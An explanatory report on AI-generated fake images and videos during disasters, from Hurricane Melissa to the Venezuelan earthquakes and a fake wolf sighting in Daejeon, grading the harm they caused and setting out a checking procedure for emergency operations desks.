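# Synthetic media in emergencies and the safeguards that AI tools for crisis response need

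## Emergencies, synthetic media and the decisions they affect

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that a generative AI model has produced or substantially altered. During floods, wildfires and attacks, they now circulate among real reports on social media. Emergency services check social media for news of damage and of people in need, and residents check it to find out whether a danger is real. A fake picture of a burning hillside may therefore cause residents to flee or emergency services to send a crew.

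Synthetic media adds to older kinds of misleading material, which people never had much trouble producing without AI. Recycled footage is real footage of an earlier or different event that someone presents as the current one, such as last year's flood posted as this morning's. An edited image is a real photograph that someone has retouched or recombined with ordinary software. If a generative model does a substantial part of the altering, the result counts as synthetic. Plain rumours can spread without a picture. Scientific American's *Why Disasters Like Hurricanes Milton and Helene Unleash So Much Misinformation* (2024) lists the falsehoods that followed two American hurricanes, and most were plain rumours. People claimed, for example, that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was seizing people's property and that the government had engineered a storm to get at lithium deposits.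 The article mentions only one AI image, of a tearful girl holding a puppy in a flooded town, which people viewed millions of times.

### One warning, step by step

The effect false content can have depends on who is deciding, what they are deciding and how fast. *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* (Mileti and Sorensen, 2015) divides a warning into periods. Warning delay is the time from the detection of a threat to the first alert, and diffusion is the time from that alert until people receive it. Protective action initiation is the time people then take to start protecting themselves, such as by walking to higher ground. The flash flood of July 4, 2025, on the Guadalupe River in Kerr County, Texas, shows how the decision passes from one person to the next.

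The Austin/San Antonio office of the National Weather Service covers 33 counties around the clock, and its staff use radar, rainfall, weather models and river gauges to decide when to issue warnings. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) explains that these alerts travel over a national network to mobile phones in the affected area and to radio and television. FEMA provides the network but does not review or approve the alerts' content. The lowest grade of flash flood warning does not trigger phone alerts, so the office had chosen to issue all of its flash flood warnings at a higher grade. A forecaster issued the first one for Kerr County at 1:14 a.m., according to a timeline in The Texas Tribune (2025). The river at Hunt, a small town upstream of the county seat, began to rise steeply around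 3 a.m., well over an hour and a half later.

The emergency manager, the official who coordinates preparation, warnings and response for a town, county, region or country, is responsible for local measures. Kerr County's emergency manager was at home ill, he later told lawmakers (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The sheriff said he first learned of the flooding at about 4:20. Two minutes later, a firefighter radioed to ask for a CodeRED message telling Hunt residents to find higher ground. CBS News describes CodeRED as the county's system for sending recorded calls and texts to phones. The dispatcher answered that a supervisor had to approve the message, according to radio audio obtained by KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station.

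Accounts conflict on when the county's message went out. The sheriff testified that a supervisor approved it within a minute but that it did not go out until 5:01, while a second report from KSAT (2025) found no record of any alert before 5:34. City records in The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information* (2025) show one person receiving a county alert at 5:02, which favours the sheriff's time. The river crested at 37.52 feet at Hunt at 5:10. Even if the message went out at 5:01, residents who depended on it had nine minutes before the crest, and the water was already high.

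Meanwhile, dispatchers were deciding where to send help. Flood calls started at about 3:30 a.m., and Ligon, a reporter who covered the sheriff's testimony, wrote that one two-person team handled more than 600 in the first few hours. If "few" means three, each dispatcher had about 36 seconds per call, which is too little time to investigate a claim.

Deciding on an evacuation and announcing it takes time, even when the right people are already together. Sorensen and Mileti (2018), in *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation*, reconstructed the evacuation below California's Oroville Dam in February 2017, when erosion was advancing toward the emergency spillway. The Butte County sheriff happened to be at the command post. He learned of the danger at about 3:30 p.m., heard from the engineers that perhaps an hour remained, and decided to evacuate at 3:50. The first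 public message went out at 4:21, when about half of that hour had gone. Sorensen and Mileti estimate that the lack of a prewritten message caused 15 to 20 minutes of the delay. Two counties further downstream took 63 and 93 minutes from notification to first message.

### Why people check before they act

Residents are the last to decide, and they rarely decide immediately. Most people believe they are safe as they go about their day, and a warning contradicts that belief. Mileti and Sorensen describe the usual first reaction as denial, followed by a search for more information, which researchers call milling. They class panic, which officials often fear, as a myth. *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a National Academies review of the research, describes milling as understanding the message, believing it, working out whether it applies to oneself, and asking others what they make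 of it. Milling occurs whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. Mileti and Peek (2000) had also concluded that people respond to warnings of floods, earthquakes, explosions and toxic chemicals according to the same principles. People also wait to gather their families, and households with children or pets are slower to leave.

After Hawaii's false missile alert, most of the residents asked about their response told researchers that they had looked for more information instead of seeking shelter immediately, according to *Don't panic*, a summary from the University of Georgia's College of Public Health.

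Ali Asgary and Maleknaz Nayebi, in York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies*, write that people search for information through two networks: a vertical one of government, emergency agencies and reputable media, and a horizontal one of friends, family and neighbours. Lindell and Perry, whose Protective Action Decision Model sets out the stages between warning and response, argue that the more ambiguous a warning is, the more time people spend seeking and processing information rather than preparing to act. The standard advice is therefore that a message should give its source, the threat, the location, what to do and by when, and when it expires.

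Synthetic media can do the most damage when people have just received an alert and are looking for a second sign that it is true. A fabricated video can supply that sign for a danger that does not exist, or seem to refute a real one. The National Academies note that an official warning becomes more credible when friends pass it on, and that misleading content can gain credibility the same way. Research on tornadoes puts the best lead time for a warning at 15 minutes to just over 30, because people given much longer are less likely to follow the guidance promptly. Ten minutes spent wondering about a video would use up a large part of that time.

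It is less clear how much of the checking people do on social media. At Oroville, Sorensen and Mileti found that social media played a minor part in delivering the first or later warnings. That was in 2017, in small towns and countryside, and the danger had been building for days. Yet the Butte County sheriff had learned of the growing hole in the dam's main spillway from social media, which is a fair argument against telling officials to ignore social media.

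### Two costly errors

Anyone who receives an unverified report can go wrong by acting on a false one or by ignoring a true one.

False reports can cause needless evacuations and send crews to the wrong place. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), a study of AI-written disaster posts, describes how a fabricated plea from a plausible address could become a stop on rescuers' route, and how a large number of these pleas could create a false cluster of need that draws boats and medical teams away. People also act on rumours without waiting for officials. After false stories about arsonists spread during Oregon's 2020 wildfires, civilians, some of them armed, set up roadblocks and questioned residents trying to evacuate.

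Failing to act on a true warning can be deadly. Flooding killed 117 people in Kerr County, Texas, where a girls' summer camp on the river had not evacuated in time "despite ample opportunity to do so", the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) concluded.

Responders can reasonably believe every plea while they have boats to spare, since a wasted trip is less serious than a death. Once there are more pleas than crews, sending a boat to a false address leaves people at a real one without help.

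A related worry is that people will stop heeding warnings if earlier ones came to nothing. Mileti and Sorensen call this "cry wolf" effect a myth, especially when officials explain why the predicted event did not happen, and say that belief in it has led emergency managers to hold warnings back. Avantika Gori, a flood-risk researcher whom The Texas Tribune interviewed after the Kerr County flood, thought that alert fatigue could be part of the problem there, since people often receive flood watches that no flood follows. The two views differ less than they seem to. A watch means only that conditions favour flooding, and Gori, Mileti and Sorensen all observe that people do not reliably tell a watch from a warning. An alarm can also be based on a true report even if no disaster follows. The Oroville spillway held, but the erosion was real and the sheriff was right to act on it.

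Screening reports before anyone acts on them can produce two kinds of error. A false positive flags a genuine report as fabricated, and a false negative misses a fabricated one. In an invented example, 1,000 pleas for rescue arrive in one night and 50 are fabricated. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are fabricated before any screening, is therefore 5%. The filter in this example catches 80% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine pleas.

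- Of the 50 fabricated pleas, it flags 40 and misses 10, the false negatives.
- Of the 950 genuine pleas, it flags 95, the false positives.

The filter flags 135 pleas, and 95 of them, about 70%, come from people who need help. If 500 of the 1,000 pleas were fabricated, the same filter would flag 400 fabrications and 50 genuine pleas, so almost nine in ten flags would be right. In the first hours of a disaster, nobody knows what share of the pleas is fabricated, so a filter's advertised accuracy is little help in deciding what to do with any one flag.

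### Provenance and veracity

That count overstates how well the filter works, because it assumes that the filter detects falsehood. A detector here is software that estimates whether content was generated by AI. It addresses provenance, which is where content came from and how it was made or edited. A rescuer needs to know about veracity, which is whether what the content says about the world is true, whoever or whatever made it.

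Zhou and Zhan use simple cases to separate whether AI wrote a message from whether the message is false. People type false rumours themselves, and an official warning stays true when an AI system rewords it correctly. Someone who really is trapped may use a large language model (an AI model, trained on text, that writes, translates and summarises) to put a plea for help into the local language. Suppose that, on the night with 50 fabrications, AI wrote all of them and 100 of the genuine callers used AI to translate. A detector that never made a mistake about authorship would flag 150 pleas, two-thirds of them true. It would also pass any hoax that someone had typed by hand. Better detectors would not fix this, because the error is using authorship as a reason to reject a message.

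Labels have the same limit. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that knowing a work is synthetic does not show whether it is accurate or what its maker intended, and that synthetic images can serve honest purposes such as infographics. Correctly labelled content can still be false. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a case in which Chinese authorities detained the publisher of a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post carried an AI label. Conversely, recycled footage is real, but the claim attached to it is false.

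Establishing whether a claim is true requires checking it against an independent source, such as a camera, a sensor or a person on site. In Kerr County, the river gauge at Hunt and the firefighter who reported water over the highway could each have provided corroboration.

### AI as a source of reports and as a reader of them

Generative models produce false images and pleas for help, but they also help responders and the public. Much of the work for responders is social sensing, which means extracting reports of damage, danger and need from public social media posts. Zhou and Zhan review systems that find posts about damaged buildings or broken gas pipelines, map them and summarise them for emergency services. One of these, VictimFinder, identified rescue requests from Hurricane Harvey with an F1 score of 0.919, where 1 means no missed requests and no false alarms. The management scientist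 David Rand suggested in Scientific American that FEMA give a chatbot the contents of its rumour-correction page and let the public talk to it.

The two roles overlap when a synthetic post enters a social-sensing system. VictimFinder's task is to recognise messages that ask for rescue, so that other software can extract the address. Its task does not include checking whether anyone is at that address, so a well-written fake plea would count as a correct hit.

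## Documented cases from 2023 to 2026 and the harm they did

Synthetic media circulated about at least eight real or supposed emergencies between 2023 and 2026, from a false explosion at the Pentagon to floods in the US state of Georgia. Journalists, fact-checkers and researchers found many fakes but few consequences. The worst reported disruption followed the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, when a tsunami rumour sent people running. There is no sign that AI produced the rumour.

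### From a false explosion to real wildfires

In May 2023, an image of an explosion near the Pentagon that never happened spread online. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* classes the image as synthetic and links it to official denials and a brief dip in share prices at about the same time. Some traders, or trading software that reacts to news, may have sold because of the image, but the only evidence for this is the timing. The fake was easy to refute because people at the Pentagon could see that there had been no explosion.

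Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the south-eastern United States in autumn 2024. The AI image of a girl with a puppy drew millions of views, but the reported harm came from rumours. Conspiracy theories on social media hampered relief efforts after Helene, according to *After the Flood Came the Lies* (Long, 2026), a look back at the storm two years later. FEMA, the American Red Cross and local governments used some of their resources to counter false claims about the federal response, according to CBS News' *As L.A. fires burn*. Nobody seems to have worked out how much they diverted from other work.

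The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 destroyed more than 18,000 buildings and forced more than 200,000 residents to evacuate. AI-made videos, some crude and some realistic, showed the Hollywood sign in flames. The Los Angeles Fire Department's spokesman, Erik Scott, denied that the department was asking the public to help fight the fires, a false claim that could have brought untrained people to the fire line. FEMA reopened its rumour-correction page, last used for Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Much of the misinformation that officials corrected did not involve AI. One popular video supposedly showed firefighters putting out flames with women's handbags; the footage was real, but the bags were the canvas ones that crews use on small fires.

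The synthetic part of the Los Angeles material is unusually well studied. Elhosary, Issaka and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating the Crisis or Misinforming the Public?*, collected 83 posts on X with images or videos that ten fact-checking organisations had identified as AI-made. In 23 of them, someone had added flames or other elements to a real scene, and eight impersonated public figures. The researchers judged that 35 of the posts set out to illustrate the disaster and 30 to mislead, by showing panic or by showing fire in places that were not burning. The posts gathered about 8 million likes. (The paper's totals and averages imply 92 posts rather than 83, so that figure is good only for a sense of scale.)

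Elhosary and colleagues then read the first hundred relevant comments under each post, 8,300 in all, and found that 81% treated the picture as misinformation. Commenters are a small minority of viewers, so this figure does not show how most viewers reacted. Someone who believed the picture and started packing the car would probably not have stopped to comment. Many commenters had learned that the picture was fake from other people's replies or from a community note, a correction that X users write and attach to a post. Some called the images deeply distressing, some asked whether the fires were still burning, and many felt deceived. Elhosary and colleagues also repeat press reports that fakes complicated the emergency response, but they measured only posts and comments, so they cannot confirm this.

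There is much less evidence from British Columbia's wildfire season of August 2025, when AI-generated images clogged social media. The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates* quotes a statement that York University published in response. Drawing on their work on emergency management, the York researchers warned that such images can disrupt a disaster response. The quoted passage includes no example of a crew or resident in British Columbia acting on a fake.

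### Hurricane Melissa, October 2025

Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in late October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class. It was the first big natural disaster since OpenAI had launched Sora, its latest text-to-video tool, four weeks earlier. Journalists at the news agency AFP found dozens of fake videos, most with the visible watermark that Sora adds to show that a clip is AI-made (*AI-generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica*, 2025).

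The videos included false newscasts, severe floods and a woman crying for help while holding babies in a roofless house. In others, supposed Jamaicans partied, boated and jet-skied as the storm came in. Before landfall, these cheerful clips were arguably more dangerous than videos that exaggerated the damage, such as one of sharks in a hotel pool, because they suggested that nobody needed to prepare.

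Chan and Sobhan (2025), in *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media*, reported for the Associated Press that the fakes had drawn millions of views on X, TikTok and Instagram. They included the shark video and one that showed Kingston's airport in ruins. Some clips seemed to reuse footage of old disasters, so recycled and synthetic material were already hard to tell apart. Henry Ajder, an AI expert they interviewed, thought most of the makers wanted clicks and had no political aim. X pays users for engagement with their posts, and YouTube shares advertising money, so a video that takes a few minutes to make could earn a few thousand dollars if it gets millions of views. This gives people far from Jamaica a reason to make fake videos of disasters there.

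At least one creator of fake Hurricane Melissa footage labelled it as fake. The clip, which appeared to show the hurricane's eye through an aircraft window, was first posted on TikTok on October 26 with a caption calling it a simulation and "not real". Full Fact found in *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI* that other people then posted it as genuine on Facebook, X and Instagram. The disclosure was in the caption, so it was lost when the video was reposted. TikTok removed more than two dozen fakes after AFP pointed them out.

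Many viewers believed the videos were real, even though they carried a Sora watermark. One commenter on an AI-generated video of an old man who refused to "move for a little breeze" asked God to protect "grandpa's home and mango tree". Another asked the man for more news of his property. Viewers also offered prayers for the woman with the babies.

Dana Morris Dixon, Jamaica's information minister, said she was seeing such videos in her many WhatsApp groups and urged people to follow official channels instead. Her remark matters because most evidence about who saw the fakes comes from public posts, and much of the audience for those posts was abroad and in no danger. Researchers cannot see messages in private groups, and the minister's groups presumably included many people in the path of the storm.

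No source documents a Jamaican who stayed home or fled because of a fake. AFP reported that the videos were diverting attention from safety information, which is plausible, but it gave no measure of the effect. The meteorologist Amy McGovern told AFP that in future storms such content will "eventually" lead to loss of life and property.

### The Venezuelan earthquakes, June 2026

Earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela on June 24, 2026. The official death toll was 2,295 a week later and had passed 5,000 by late July, when the United Nations estimated that up to 50,000 people were missing. In the coastal state of La Guaira, which was hit worst, relatives searched the rubble of apartment blocks, and anything that drew them away could lead to the death of someone trapped.

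On June 25 a rumour of a tsunami alert spread. False calls to evacuate sent thousands of people in La Guaira running, and hoaxes were hindering the deployment of the security forces, according to Vega Lavado's *Venezuela* (2026), a report for the Peruvian broadcaster América TV. The interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, denied that any alert existed, the Spanish news agency Europa Press reported in *El Gobierno de Venezuela descarta alertas de tsunami tras los potentes terremotos* (2026).

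The claim that the rumour slowed the rescue comes from Jorge Rodríguez, the president of the National Assembly, who said on July 1 that "the tsunami lie" had delayed the rescue of people on June 25 (RT en Español, *Una mentira puede costar vidas humanas*, 2026). *Jorge Rodríguez denuncia que campaña de noticias falsas afectó rescates* (Diaz, 2026) reports his later explanation for such a delay, which was that people fled toward the mountain and abandoned the search for victims in the rubble.

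This account calls for caution because RT is a Russian state outlet and Rodríguez was defending a government under criticism. In the July 1 speech he also denied that foreign aid was failing to arrive, and RT en Español quoted him as saying that 7,707,063 tonnes had come in. At 100 tonnes a flight, that would take some 77,000 cargo flights in a week, so he or the outlet probably meant kilograms. But América TV also reported that thousands of people fled, and an interruption on that scale very likely delayed the digging. Nobody has established how long the interruption lasted or whether anyone died because of it.

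The people who ran acted reasonably. Anyone on a coast after a strong earthquake should move to high ground if a tsunami is possible, and waiting for confirmation may be fatal. This made the rumour effective. It needed no picture, because there would be nothing to see until it was too late. Neither Rodríguez nor Cabello blamed AI for the rumour in the remarks quoted by RT en Español. An official denial did not end the problem. CiudadCCS's *Funvisis desmintió alerta de tsunami en La Guaira* (2026) reports that in July the state seismology institute, Funvisis, had to rule out a tsunami again and explain that none of the aftershocks could cause one.

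A second false report did a different kind of harm, giving relatives of the missing false hope. On the night of July 22, four weeks after the earthquakes, a claim spread online that rescuers had found three people alive at OPP 26, a complex of 12-storey housing blocks in La Guaira. Some relatives rushed to the site before the civil protection agency said the rescues were false. Naiti Sarria, who was looking for her 74-year-old mother-in-law, told reporters that such stories give people hope even though "you know those things are impossible". AFP's *Fake news about quake victims gives Venezuelans false hope* (2026) does not attribute the claim to AI, and text alone could have started it.

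Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found people using AI to fabricate collapsed buildings and recreate victims after the earthquakes in Venezuela, according to *La IA para desinformar sobre los terremotos en Venezuela* (Navarro Sorolla, 2026). Three days later, *Desinformación sobre la llegada de los rescatistas y las ayudas a Venezuela* (Artuch, 2026) described an AI image and false messages about the arrival of rescue teams and aid.

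The best-documented fake showed the Los Pastores hotel, in the state of Carabobo, partly collapsed among rubble and fallen power lines. One Facebook post of it had more than 1,700 reactions and 286 shares. Sanchez Bustamante (2026), in *Es falsa la imagen que muestra el supuesto derrumbe parcial*, reported that the picture carried the mark of Google's Gemini model and that a check for Google's hidden watermark confirmed the origin. When she contacted the hotel, its representatives sent a video of the undamaged building and said that specialists in risk management and public safety had inspected it.

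It is unclear from the hotel's statement, as she quotes it, why the specialists came. If they came because of the image, it diverted trained inspectors from buildings with real damage. This would be the clearest case of a synthetic picture changing an operation in Venezuela. If the visit was routine, the image's only known effects are some reactions and shares on Facebook and a denial from the hotel.

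### China and Georgia

Fake disaster videos spread quickly during China's severe storms and floods in the summer of 2026. In the BBC's *AI or real?* (2026), correspondent Stephen McDonell examined some of the most popular ones. The BBC reported that the videos were causing real-world problems, that AI-made content was becoming harder to identify, and that the government had promised a crackdown, which in China can mean detention for posting a fake. The BBC's short summary of the video does not describe the problems, so it is unclear whether they were needless evacuations or only complaints.

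In November 2026, floods hit Fannin County in the mountains of northern Georgia. Crews carried out 97 water rescues and nobody died, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Fannin County reports zero fatalities after 97 water rescues following floods* (2026). The county's emergency management agency then warned residents that fabricated images and false reports made with AI were circulating and complicating the recovery. It also said that local agencies often lack the staff to monitor and correct false claims as they appear. The Atlanta Focal's *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery* (2026) reports the warning but does not identify any fake images or delayed repairs. According to Lupiani's *North Georgia flooding* (2026), the false claims that county officials are known to have rebutted were about the cause of the flooding. Such claims may anger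 people, but they do not misdirect crews.

### Grading the harm

The table compares these cases on a five-step scale. False content can be seen, be believed, cause distress, change what people do, or change an operation, meaning that responders use their time, staff or equipment differently. For each emergency, the table gives the furthest step documented or officially claimed. It separates synthetic media from false content with no known connection to AI.

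| Emergency | Synthetic media | Other false content | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2023 | Changed what people did (possibly) | None reported | Share prices dipped at about the same time |
| Helene and Milton, 2024 | Seen | Changed an operation | Agencies moved resources to rebuttal; amount unknown |
| Los Angeles, 2025 | Caused distress | Changed an operation (rebuttal work) | Comments on X; officials' published corrections |
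| British Columbia, 2025 | Seen | None reported | A university's general warning |
| Melissa, 2025 | Believed, with some distress | Seen | Comments under the videos |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Seen | Changed an operation | Officials' claim about the rescue; press reports of people fleeing |
| China, 2026 | Seen | None reported | "Real-world problems" without detail |
| Fannin County, 2026 | Changed an operation (claimed) | Seen | Officials' statement without an example |

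People and agencies sometimes act on a false report without believing it. Some of the relatives who hurried to OPP 26 may not have believed the report, but a small hope was enough reason to make the journey when staying away might have led to a death. A fire department likewise has to answer a rumour that most residents find ridiculous, in case a few believe it. Counting only the people who believe false content therefore understates the harm it can do in an emergency.

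A British study graded a larger set of cases by a stricter method. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, took 112 items that the charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026 and that involved, or may have involved, AI. Fifteen concerned accidents, disasters or emergencies. For each item they asked a sequence of questions:

- Was the claim substantively false, or wrong only in a detail?
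- Would acting on it have any serious consequence?
- Did enough people believe it for that to happen?
- Did the believers have the means and the motive to act?

An item had to pass every question to count as potentially harmful. Of the 112, 46 did and 66 did not.

Several of the emergency items had little potential for harm. A false image from the Los Angeles fires showed a supercar standing intact among the flames, but believing it would not change what a person did. AI-made pictures of a knife attack on an English train in November 2025 matched what witnesses had described, so they misled people only about where the pictures came from. A fake view of Hurricane Melissa from an aircraft fooled many viewers, but most of them lived outside the storm's track and had no decision to make about it. View counts were also a poor guide to harm, since more than half of the 22 items with at least a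 million views had little or no potential for it.

The study is less reassuring for emergency managers than its numbers make it seem. It covers only what a British fact-checker chose to check, mostly politics, and infers audience reactions from public responses, so it is likely to miss what a family in Jamaica sees on WhatsApp. The method also excludes brief fear or anger, so it would not count some of what the third step of the scale records. AI's role is uncertain in much of the sample. Full Fact's verdict was unequivocal in 33 of the 112 cases and "almost certainly" or similar in 13 more. The figures measure potential for harm, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say further research would have to show whether the harm happened.

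### Whether AI has made the danger new

Some experts think generative AI has made this a different kind of problem. Chan and Sobhan note that hoaxes have always followed disasters but people usually debunked them quickly, and that the new tools make realistic clips easy to produce. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that analyses online misinformation, told them that the old giveaways, such as garbled text and missing fingers, are disappearing. Viewers also expect chaos and poor image quality in a disaster zone, as the disinformation researcher Jason Davis pointed out to CBS News, so they miss flaws in a fake flood that would expose a fake portrait. The volume has grown too, with confirmed or suspected AI content making up 24% of Full Fact's checks during the British study, up from 8% a year earlier.

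The Los Pastores image suggests a further concern, that a generative model can show damage to a specific building with a name and address. Responders and residents act on that kind of detail. Someone passing off old footage, by contrast, has to find a clip that resembles the place, and a viewer who knows the street may spot the difference.

The argument that synthetic media continues an older misinformation problem rests on the documented cases. Of the eight emergencies, Helene and Venezuela had the most serious reports of a hampered response, and the reported cause in both was rumour. Convincing AI videos were already circulating during the Los Angeles fires, but CBS News reported that footage taken out of context was still one of the most common forms of misinformation. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) compared AI-made posts with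 other misleading posts among 91,452 that X users had flagged through community notes, and found that the AI-made ones were more often meant to entertain, a description that also fits the sharks in a swimming pool.

Distance also limits the harm that fakes do. When an AI image showed the Burj Khalifa, Dubai's tallest tower, on fire after an Iranian attack, people in Dubai knew it was false, and people elsewhere who believed it could not usefully act on it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that audiences accept false claims about foreign events more readily because they know less about them. If that holds generally, many spectacular fakes will be believed mainly by people who cannot act on them.

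That protection fails when the people in danger cannot check for themselves. Residents can look at a tower, but they cannot see a wave still out at sea, a dam upstream at night or a fire behind the next ridge. The tsunami rumour was of this type, and a synthetic video of a failing dam would be too if it reached the towns below the dam.

The evidence on harm so far favours the continuity view. This does not show that a synthetic item is less dangerous than a rumour, because rumours are far more numerous and would do more damage in total even if each one did less. Nobody has compared the two like for like. Elhosary and colleagues call for experiments and surveys on how people respond to AI-made crisis images compared with real ones, because comments cannot answer that question. The absence of documented deaths is also weak evidence. If a Jamaican saw the jet-ski videos, stayed in a flimsy house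 and was injured, the hospital would record the injury but not the videos.

Synthetic media also appears to have changed what people do outside natural disasters. The British study cites a press report that an AI video about a supposed coup in France fooled an African leader into contacting President Emmanuel Macron. The study also describes an AI image about the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025. It showed a man resembling Arsen Ostrovsky, who had been injured in the attack, smiling while a woman applied fake blood to his face. People responded with antisemitic abuse, accusations that the attack was staged, and threats against Ostrovsky.

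### Real footage taken for fake

The Bondi image was a fake used to discredit a real injury, but fakes can also cast doubt on real footage without anyone intending it. During Melissa, the US Air Force's Hurricane Hunters, who fly into storms to take measurements, had genuine video from inside the hurricane. The many fakes in circulation appear to have led people to question whether that video was real, according to The Weather Network.

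Viewers who had just learned that the clip from an aircraft window was AI-made had good grounds to suspect the Hurricane Hunters' real footage, which showed the same kind of view of the same storm in the same week. In the Los Angeles sample, about a quarter of the comments came from people who were confused or unsure whether what they saw was true. All the posts in that sample were AI-made, so their caution did them no harm. But the same caution about a neighbour's genuine video of water coming up the road would lose them time.

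Official advice can add to the problem. Dixon correctly told Jamaicans that many of the videos in her WhatsApp groups were fake, and she urged them to listen to official channels. But the same groups can carry true reports from people who are already flooded, sometimes before officials have them, as social media did with the damaged spillway at Oroville. People who are told to distrust everything unofficial may dismiss those reports along with the hoaxes.

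Some evidence suggests that a general feeling of being misled affects behaviour. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite work by Hameleers, Van der Meer and Brosius (2020) in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, which linked feeling "disinformed" to lower compliance with COVID-19 guidelines. The link need not be causal, because people who already distrust the authorities may be quicker both to feel misled and to ignore advice. People also have weeks to change their minds in a pandemic, whereas a resident who dismisses a real video during a flash flood may not have time to see another.

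## Checking an image or report before acting on it

Between November 2025 and April 2026, fake pictures prompted responders to stop trains in England, warn a Japanese town about a bear and search the wrong part of a South Korean city for a wolf. Each picture reached an operations desk, the room or office where a railway, town hall or fire service receives reports and decides how to respond. In all three cases, looking at the picture did not establish in time whether it was genuine. The useful lessons therefore concern what else staff could check and what they did while they were unsure.

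### Three fakes that responders acted on

On the night of December 3, 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. Nobody reported damage, but a picture then spread on social media that seemed to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. This delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). Two weeks later, *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, still described the picture's origin as unverified and the use of AI as suspected.

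Network Rail treated the picture as it would a worried phone call from a member of the public. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, explained the procedure in a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). Response teams slow or stop trains and send staff to look. At the same time, they compare the report with drivers' accounts, CCTV and the sensors on the structure. Hendy gave no times for the steps, so it is unclear which took most of the hour and a half.

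A week earlier Onagawa, a town in northern Japan, had posted a warning on X with an AI-generated picture of a bear in a residential area at night. A company president had sent the town the picture in good faith. Bears had killed a record 13 people in Japan that year, and the town had announced a sighting in another district the weekend before, so staff "didn't have much doubt", an official told AFP (The Standard, *Japan town retracts latest AI bear image*). The town told schoolchildren to travel in groups or by school bus, and children at a nursery school near the supposed sighting did not play outside.

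Meanwhile, the staff ran the picture through two apps. One rated it as probably AI-generated and the other as probably not. The town withdrew the post on Wednesday afternoon, after the person who had made the picture got in touch. He worked for the company and had made it for fun, but a colleague thought it was real and reported it to the boss. The official said the picture had arrived on Wednesday morning, but Kumamap, a website that collects bear sightings, dates the town's post to 7 p.m. on Tuesday. If Kumamap's date is right, the false warning was up overnight.

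A fake picture disrupted the search for an escaped wolf in Daejeon, South Korea. Neukgu, a two-year-old wolf, dug under the fence of the O-World zoo on the morning of April 8, 2026, and the picture, which showed a wolf at a nearby intersection, soon circulated. Officials in the on-site situation room noticed it, consulted zoo staff and passed it to the media and the city government, according to The Independent's *Search for escaped wolf in South Korea enters fourth day* (2026). The city sent out an alert that the wolf was in an urban area. Parents rushed to collect children from a primary school, which closed the next day. Search teams moved from the hills to the neighbourhood in the picture, and officials used the picture in their briefings, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"I Did It for Fun"... Man in His 40s Arrested*. A fire department source later said the situation had been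 urgent and "we couldn't verify further".

Police arrested a man who admitted making the picture, which they said had delayed the wolf's capture "by as many as nine days" (The Peninsula, *S. Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf*, 2026). The wolf was free for nine days in total, and the picture cannot account for most of that time. At about 10:20 on the first night, a drone with a thermal camera located the real wolf near its enclosure. The team lost it at around 1:30 a.m. while changing the drone's battery, according to Financial News' *Daejeon O-World wolf still not captured* (2026). Rain then grounded the drones. Searchers found the wolf after six days but lost it again, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Finally Found After Six Days... Authorities Lose Track of Neukgu the Wolf*. The search probably lost some of the first 13 hours because of the picture.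 That may still have mattered, because experts thought the wolf was most likely to head home in the first 48 hours.

### A procedure for the desk

The steps below combine what Network Rail does with checks that could have exposed the pictures in Onagawa and Daejeon. Several people can do the checks at once. The precaution in step 6 should start as soon as a report describes a serious danger, before anyone has finished checking.

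1. Log the source: who sent the report, when, and whether that person saw the danger or only a picture of it. Ask for the original file and the name of whoever took it.
2. Look for earlier copies with a reverse image search, which finds matching pictures on the web.
3. Match the place and time. Compare buildings and signs with maps and street photographs, and the light and weather with conditions at the stated hour.
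4. Call someone who can see the spot and did not send the report, such as a train driver or the school next door.
5. Check any cameras and sensors that cover the place.
6. Meanwhile, take the cheapest precaution that the desk can reverse.
7. Record the decision, the time, the reason and the finding that would end the precaution.

In Onagawa, asking who took the picture would probably have shown that it was fake. The president got it from an employee, and that employee knew the colleague who had made it, so two phone calls might have been enough.

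Honest callers also pass on fakes. The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025) describes a 2025 prank in which people used AI images of a "homeless man" to stage home invasions, and the panic led to false emergency calls in the United States and Britain. This source is an AI-written summary in an incident monitor, so its details may be unreliable. A dispatcher who calls back may reach a frightened person at a real address, which seems to confirm the report. It helps to ask whether the caller has seen the intruder in person or only in a picture.

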